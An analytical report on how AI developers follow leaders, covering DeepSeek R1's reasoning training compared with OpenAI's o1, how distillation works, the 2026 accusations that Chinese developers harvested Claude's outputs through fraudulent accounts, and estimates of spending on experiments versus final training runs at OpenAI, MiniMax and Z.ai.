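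DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. The method explores many possible continuations and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. A Go position allows a limited number of moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. When the team capped the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a network to judge half-finished reasoning was also very difficult, so the model did not keep improving from its own searches.

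DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning failed too, because the models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, were too small. They produced longer answers that repeated themselves and did not score meaningfully better on AIME. The team got substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. Even at 32 billion, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced an AIME score of 47.0%, about the same as QwQ-32B's and far below R1-Zero's. A team that had only small models could have tried the right method and concluded that it did not work.

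All three were reasonable ideas, and nothing in OpenAI's post ruled them out. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures do not prove that step-by-step rewards or tree search can never work. Their account confirms that a follower had to search for a working method, but they don't report how much compute the failed attempts used.

### Comparing the compute

The final training of R1 cost only $294,000, at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Generating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total excludes the base model, preliminary experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, and failed attempts.

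Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute, including the base model, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. The tenfold difference is uncertain because Epoch calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that training it to reason added relatively little compute.

If those assumptions hold, the tenfold difference has little to do with copying o1. Pre-training V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (six times its 37 billion active weights times its 14.8 trillion tokens), which is most of Epoch's figure for R1. The comparison is therefore mainly between the pre-training of V3-Base and that of GPT-4o. DeepSeek may have pre-trained its base model far more efficiently, but that efficiency would not have depended on o1.

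The low cost of the last step does help explain why followers appeared so quickly. A developer with a strong base model could add reasoning much faster than it could pre-train a new model. DeepSeek's two reinforcement-learning runs lasted under twelve days in total. Epoch AI argues that a developer who instantly understood a rival's innovation would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, but that delay applies to innovations in pre-training.

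### Imitation or parallel work

DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, so the method did not come from OpenAI. Applying GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

That gain is modest for an algorithm that later helped to raise V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The benchmarks differ, and almost everything around the algorithm had changed too. In the earlier work, a trained network supplied the rewards, the model was small, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for a long chain of thought. In the later experiment on a 32-billion-weight model, DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's two charts were evidence for making these changes, since they showed that longer training and longer reasoning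 both continued to improve results. Seeing those charts may well have led DeepSeek to extend its own method further and sooner.

Other parts of the idea predated o1. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of the trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers had published in May 2022. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had already been using a special tag to generate reasoning that users did not see. The venture-capital firm Sequoia, introducing a podcast interview with o1's researchers, called the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail for many leading AI labs". An investor's podcast introduction is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other sources.

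DeepSeek also tested whether its method depended on o1's outputs, which had begun to appear on the web by late 2024 and could have entered a base model's training data. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1's launch. The trained version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method can therefore produce some reasoning ability in a model that never saw text from o1. It isn't clear from Guo and colleagues' description whether they also ran the test before o1's launch. If they did, DeepSeek already had a working method when OpenAI announced o1.

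The contrary view is that o1 mattered mainly through the proof-of-concept effect, sometimes called the "four-minute mile" effect. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, uses the comparison to explain why the leading models are so close together. He writes that nobody ran a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in 1954, and that five more runners did it in the next two years. Krishnan cites the reasoning models that quickly followed o1 as the standard example in AI.

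The timing supports this. The published ingredients had been available for months or years without anyone producing a model like o1, and then several laboratories produced one within about five months. But Krishnan also lists strong competition, a shared pool of ideas, and similar access to money and compute, any of which could lead laboratories to build similar models at about the same time without one inspiring the others. Similarly, the five runners were presumably already close to a four-minute mile before Bannister's race.

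DeepSeek found that its method needed a strong base model, and it released V3 only in December 2024, about a month before R1. If DeepSeek had been planning reasoning training all along, the completion of V3, rather than the announcement of o1, may have determined when R1 came out.

DeepSeek probably developed most of its method itself, with o1 giving it the confidence to train for longer, allow much longer answers and keep going after early failures. That could have saved months, as seeing GPT-3 may have done for Google and DeepMind. It would have saved much less time for a developer without a strong base model or experience with reinforcement learning.

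### AlphaFold 2 and the value of prior work

The academic team that built RoseTTAFold in the seven months after DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2 had more specific hints than DeepSeek did. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used a single network to turn alignments, which line up the sequences of related proteins to show which parts vary together, into a structure. It also knew that the network used attention (a way of weighing how different parts of the input relate) and that its final part handled rotations of the molecule consistently.

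RoseTTAFold nevertheless scored about ten points below AlphaFold 2, while R1 matched o1 in mathematics. So how close a follower gets does not depend only on how much the leader discloses. DeepSeek had its own algorithm, a very large base model and hundreds of chips for the final run. RoseTTAFold's academic team trained on 64 of Nvidia's older V100 chips for four weeks, according to Epoch AI. It is unclear how much of the accuracy gap more compute would have closed.

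### After DeepSeek published

OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but DeepSeek published R1's method four months after o1's release, so later developers had a much easier task than DeepSeek had. They could read which rewards had worked, how large a model the method needed and which approaches had wasted time, and could download the weights. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among people who apply reinforcement learning to language models. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) still used GRPO as the baseline for a new method, which beat it by an average of 6.0 points across five mathematical benchmarks.

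## Training a model on a rival's outputs

DeepSeek's release of R1 let other developers train on the model's outputs as well as use its training method. Anyone could have R1 write solutions to thousands of problems and train a smaller model to reproduce them, which is called distillation. Developers can do much the same with a closed model by paying for access to it. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a huge scale, and the two sides still disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains.

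### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. At each position in a text, training reduces the loss

loss = − Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

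An outside developer usually sees only the token w that the teacher actually wrote. The loss is then

loss = − log q(w)

which is the same as in ordinary pre-training. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "therefore" 30% and "thus" 10%. A student with access to the probabilities learns all three from one example. A student that sees only text gets one of the three words, and needs many similar examples to learn the proportions. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the two losses are equal, so text contains the same information with more noise.

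Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original form of distillation is impossible with a closed model because its API does not return the information a student needs. Open weights remove that obstacle, but the teacher and student may split text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not line up. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a forum post, mentions workarounds, such as matching the models' internal layers or translating between their vocabularies. Most of what people now call distillation is training on a stronger model's text, which Lambert would rather call synthetic data.

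### Why imitation is cheaper than trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a good answer before it can learn from one. DeepSeek had its model write 16 answers to each question. If a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of these groups of 16 will contain no correct answer, and it will learn nothing from them. When it succeeds, it gets a single reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, with no indication of which steps mattered.

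A teacher that can already solve the problem supplies a correct answer immediately, and the student gets a target for every token in it. The student also avoids most of the computation needed to write answers. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, 512 in each of 10,400 steps, and some were tens of thousands of tokens long. A student can learn from a much smaller set of finished solutions. Each solution would be more informative if the student also had the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

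### The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1

DeepSeek tested this by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning of their own. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models reasoned better than the versions of the same models that their original developers had trained to follow instructions. Epoch AI collected the scores for the Qwen models:

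| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored far higher on AIME than the 47.0% that DeepSeek got from a model of the same size using reinforcement learning alone. For a model of that size, training on a strong teacher's outputs worked better than a long run of reinforcement learning, and it cost less, excluding the cost of building the teacher.

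How far a student falls short of R1 depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-weight model came within five points of R1 on MATH but was 24 points behind on AIME, which is much harder. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, the smallest model scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that reported only MATH scores could make a very small model look like a near match for R1. The column of active weights also understates R1's size, since R1 has 671 billion weights in total and can store more knowledge than any of its students.

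### From copying style to copying reasoning

Two years earlier, imitation had looked unpromising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT and similar sources. Human raters judged these models competitive with ChatGPT, but on standard benchmarks they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its accuracy, and the raters had often missed the difference. The team concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating closed ones.

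R1's chains of thought, often called reasoning traces, were more useful to copy than ChatGPT's short answers, which rarely showed the working. The traces contain intermediate steps, including checks and corrections, that a student model can reuse on new problems. In mathematics and programming, the developer can also test the final answers and discard solutions that fail. Traces are also long, so each question yields far more training text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training but more than 25 times the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

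The later results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. The distilled Qwen models did best in competition mathematics, which their training examples covered well, and the 2023 team had also found that imitation worked on tasks with good coverage. The base models were also better by then, an improvement the team had recommended. The distilled models still trailed R1 by more on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, than on MATH.

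### The accusations of 2026

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying by extracting the chains of thought that OpenAI hid from users. DeepSeek's test on a Qwen model older than o1 does not rule out copying, because R1's own training data could still have contained text from o1.

In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* mentions a complaint from Google that one unnamed actor had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked.

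Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is a prompt and the model's response. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

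Anthropic said it could attribute each campaign "with high confidence" from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The prompts reportedly focused on programming, using software tools, and reasoning. Anthropic also claimed to have caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

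In September, Anthropic made far larger claims. It accused seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for other developers, including Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai outside China.

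| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | also accused |

Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and trained models on the responses. It also claimed that Alibaba had used Claude to build training software and to help with research on model design. If so, Alibaba got research help as well as examples to imitate.

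In the same month, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The American models they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 include Claude 3.7, released a month after R1, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. That part of the list cannot be right unless the agencies mean later updates of R1 and V3.

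### What the accused have answered, and what is established

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the September claims. A memo from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, responded to the February accusations by arguing that the United States wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with its own interests.

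The governments had already discussed the matter privately. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes meetings in Chengdu in July at which American officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by 18 September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

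Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, and some have published papers about it. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they had made from about 5,000 selected answers by OpenAI's o1. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

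Less is certain about the covert campaigns. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and advocates tighter controls on chip exports to China. It may well be right, since it can see the accounts and outsiders can't. But even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how many a developer used in training, or how much they improved the model. Distillation itself is legal. The accusations concern breaches of contract, false accounts and possible theft of intellectual property.

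American developers also learn from other companies' models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines could do this lawfully because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models.

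### How much a follower saves

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold. On MATH, the R1 students matched models that had used hundreds of times more pre-training compute, or more, but on GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI distrusts estimates that vary so much between tests, and looked for cases that covered a wider range of abilities.

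Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Reductions in tokens and in weights are different, and neither translates directly into a reduction in compute. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

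Lambert tried to judge the February accusations by converting the exchanges into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would come to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo team fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would have been reasonable, so the two companies could have improved their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Overall, he did not think distillation was crucial even to the later stages of these companies' training.

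The September figures weaken that judgement. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, around 75 to 190 times the Olmo dataset. DeepSeek's exchanges from two weeks in July would contain at least 120 billion tokens. The real totals could be much lower if the exchanges were shorter, and developers probably discarded much of the text. Still, the quantities can no longer be dismissed as too small to matter for either company.

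Interconnects points out that distillation is also a way to obtain compute. A developer that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay to use a rival's API to generate and clean data. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing the result of one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times. The saving therefore matters most to developers short of chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

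An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls text from frontier models a fantastic starting point for teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without it.

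### Why students still need reinforcement learning

Lambert doubts that distillation alone could let a follower fully catch up, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In this training, the student has to learn from its own answers rather than another model's, and generating them takes most of the compute. Epoch AI agrees that developers with little compute will probably still have to run this training themselves and build the simulated tasks, or environments, in which the model practises.

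This matters particularly for agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions and seeing the results. A student that has copied only successful attempts may fail to recover from a mistake that its teacher never made, whereas practice exposes it to its own mistakes.

A teacher model can still make the student's reinforcement learning cheaper. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which would let Claude supply the rewards, and distillers also collect tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. This could save a follower much human labour, but the follower must still pay for the student's own attempts.

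Choosing what to copy also takes research. Lambert reports many cases in which text from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. Students can also end up tuned to a few benchmarks but weak elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher to keep the same broad range of abilities.

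### Withholding the strongest models

A follower can't distil a capability until some teacher model has it. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a student model can sometimes overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet. Fast iteration and good data also contributed.

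Followers depend on a leader's outputs, so leaders can try to restrict access to them. The mildest step is to hide the model's reasoning and show only the answer, as OpenAI did with o1. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably for the same reason. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, so that the text is less useful as training data. A leader could go further and offer its best model only to selected customers, or keep it internal and still use it to generate training data for its own products.

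Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model less useful to honest customers, and a developer that doesn't sell access to a model earns nothing from it directly. Lambert thinks no leading developer will risk giving up its API.

Events in late 2026 partly tested how much protection helps. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic claimed on 12 October that new safeguards had cut by 90–99% the reasoning text distillers could extract. Anthropic had earlier claimed that Z.ai tried to copy from Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

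By late November there were signs of delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot and partly held up Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. This is the best evidence so far that distillation had been saving these companies time, but it is thin. It consists of a few anonymous accounts covering several weeks, and new American limits on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, may also have contributed to the delays. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but that estimate combines the effects of the safeguards and the chip limits.

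Z.ai also kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 in late November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion weights and claimed that a new design let it match models about three or four times larger. If that claim is true, the company could make progress through its own research while the supply of outside text was shrinking. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had predicted that losing access to rivals' outputs would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

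A leading developer can't withhold a capability that its competitors also sell. As outputs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, Moonshot reportedly began distilling from Google's and Meta's models. Developers can also distill from open-weight models. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely on these models more as they improve, partly because they are easier to modify.

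## What OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on experiments and on final training runs

A follower can skip some experiments by using distillation, published methods or knowledge of a rival's results. How much money this saves depends on the share of a leader's budget that goes to experiments. Companies rarely disclose that share, but Epoch AI's researchers have estimated it for OpenAI and for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

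### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024, and roughly a tenth of that went on final training runs. Epoch AI based the total on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost across several years' accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute that year. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so Epoch added the $3 billion and the $2 billion together.

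For the final runs, Epoch looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, around four-fifths of the total for all the models. For the other models, Epoch estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it into dollars. It assumed that training o1 and its successors from their base models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train those base models.

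These ranges are wide, but large errors would not change the main result. If GPT-4.5's final run had cost about $1.2 billion, the most the ranges allow, it would still have been less than a quarter of OpenAI's research compute spending. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%. A bigger worry is that the last quarter's spending was a projection, because the investor documents date from September 2024.

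The other $4.5 billion is what remains after subtracting the cost of the final runs. It includes synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments, though people often call it all experiment spending.

The leaders' budgets have grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025 and puts the company's commitments for all compute in 2026, including serving customers, at about $50 billion. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use of Claude. That estimate does not separate final runs from experiments, so it can't confirm the OpenAI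 result, but it suggests that leaders still spend most of their compute budgets on development.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released, allowing a delay of one quarter between spending and release. The dollar amounts in the table's last two columns are calculated from the totals and shares.

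| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into dollars with the formula

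cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, which is 989 trillion for an H800. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

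Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, which changes the cost about threefold. To estimate the overall uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly chosen values. Each time, they used the same utilisation and price for all the models, so that errors in these would not average out.

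MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. They thought their central estimate of $18 million was reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), about the same as Z.ai's. This figure is a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo.

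The totals are also uncertain. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for a full year that includes those months. If the nine-month figure is right, final runs made up less than 22.6% of MiniMax's total. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside computing providers, not the company's own hardware, so the true share of its final runs may be lower too.

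These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, compared with 10% of the spending.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a leader pays F for its final run and E for exploration, meaning all the other research compute. A follower needs a final run of its own but repeats only a fraction f of the exploration:

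leader's cost = F + E

follower's cost = F + fE

With OpenAI's figures, the final run (F) is about $0.5 billion and exploration (E) about $4.5 billion. A follower that repeats a tenth of the exploration (f = 0.1) pays $0.5 billion + 0.1 × $4.5 billion = $0.95 billion, or 19% of the leader's $5 billion. If it repeats three-tenths (f = 0.3), it pays $1.85 billion, or 37%. Even a follower that repeats no exploration must pay for the final run, so it can save at most 90%. If the leader divided its spending as MiniMax did, a follower that repeated three-tenths of the exploration would pay 46% of the leader's cost.

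Some of the leader's exploration was for models it had not yet released, which makes copying look cheaper than it is. Suppose OpenAI spent half of its $4.5 billion exploration budget on future models. Its released models then cost $2.75 billion, and a follower with f = 0.3 would pay about $1.18 billion to match them, or 43% of the leader's cost instead of 37%. The follower would also have nothing in progress for the next generation. But this calculation includes only one year of exploration, and OpenAI's 2024 models drew on research from earlier years that a follower might avoid paying for.

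Followers also buy their compute later, when chips and methods have improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a threefold yearly fall in development costs. At that rate, a follower a year behind with f = 0.3 would pay about $0.6 billion. The saving from falling costs does not come from copying, because a developer that learned nothing from the leader would also benefit from it.

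The model leaves out the cost of staff. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of what it spent on research compute. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025 and $183 million on research compute. Both companies therefore spent between two and a half and three times as much on research compute as on staff, whereas Cottier put the ratio at 16 for the projects that followed GPT-3. The comparison is loose because the newer figures include pay in shares and may cover employees who do no research. A follower that avoids nine-tenths of the experiments does not necessarily save nine-tenths of the salaries, since it needs people who can run large training jobs whichever ideas they test.

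Finally, f depends on the follower as well as on what the leader discloses. A team that misreads a hint or implements a good idea badly has to pay for experiments the leader never needed. The follower may also have to buy information, such as a rival's outputs for distillation, and the model has no term for that cost.

### Whether followers avoid exploration

Judging by OpenAI's figures, copying could save most of the cost of development. Denain and Wu reason that if followers can skip much of the exploration, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax did, if the Hailuo estimate is about right. Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

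Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's high share fits Anthropic's accusation that the company distilled Claude. This is weak support because the spending figures end in September 2025, five months before the accusation, and much of the copying could have happened too late to affect them.

The same figures also support a more pessimistic view of copying. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than three-quarters of their research compute outside final training runs, so they still had to explore a lot, whatever they learned from the leaders.

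For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If the exploration a model needs grows in proportion to its final run, then f, the share of the leader's exploration that a follower repeats, was about 0.76 for Z.ai and 0.36 for MiniMax. Excluding Hailuo would raise MiniMax's figure to about 0.76 as well. In absolute terms, however, Z.ai spent only about 4% as much as OpenAI on exploration, and MiniMax about 2%.

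The low percentages would be fair values of f only if the two companies had matched everything that OpenAI's $4.5 billion paid for. That is doubtful, since OpenAI's final runs cost at least fifteen times as much as theirs, and some of its research was for later models. The high values are based on the assumption that a developer must spend more on exploration whenever it trains a bigger model. This is partly true, because ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, but many experiments stay small however large the final run is.

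MiniMax and Z.ai were also competing for customers, so some of their exploration was presumably original research. MiniMax's total research and development expenses, including staff, rose from $189 million in 2024 to $253 million in 2025, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. A developer that only wanted to match an existing model might explore much less. EleutherAI spent about 50 cents on preliminary work for every dollar it spent on the final run of GPT-NeoX-20B. Compared with OpenAI's $9.40, that gives f = 0.05, though GPT-NeoX-20B fell well short of GPT-3.

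The most plausible interpretation is that copying saves a follower a lot of money on exploration but doesn't remove the need for it. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Data from more companies would help only partly, because the accounts would also have to separate spending on experiments that repeated known results from spending on those that tested new ideas. None of the three companies has published that breakdown.

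### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3, the model on which it built R1, covers training but not the other costs of development. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024)* bases the total on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training used 2.664 million of those hours and took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle used another 119,000 hours, and post-training used 5,000.

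DeepSeek excluded all "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. V3 used two main components that DeepSeek had already tested in its predecessor, V2: a form of attention that needs less memory, and a design that activates only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek also ran ablations on its newer ideas, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once and doing much of the arithmetic at low precision to save time and memory.

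The post-training figure also leaves out an expensive input. The 5,000 chip-hours cost only $10,000, but DeepSeek used them partly to distil reasoning from an R1-series model. A developer without such a model would have had to build one or get reasoning text from someone else.

The run also went unusually smoothly. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model, whereas Meta's engineers did so repeatedly when they trained OPT-175B. A team attempting its first run of this size can't count on the same luck and should budget for lost time.

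If DeepSeek-V3's final run took the same share of research compute as the final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only a rough illustration, because the shares cover a year's work on many models. Neither figure includes salaries. Someone trying to match V3 after DeepSeek published its methods could skip much of the exploration, but would still need engineers able to make those methods work.

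The compute used for a final training run can fall while the total compute used for development rises. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more for GPT-5 in total once experiments are counted.

### Imitation costs in manufacturing

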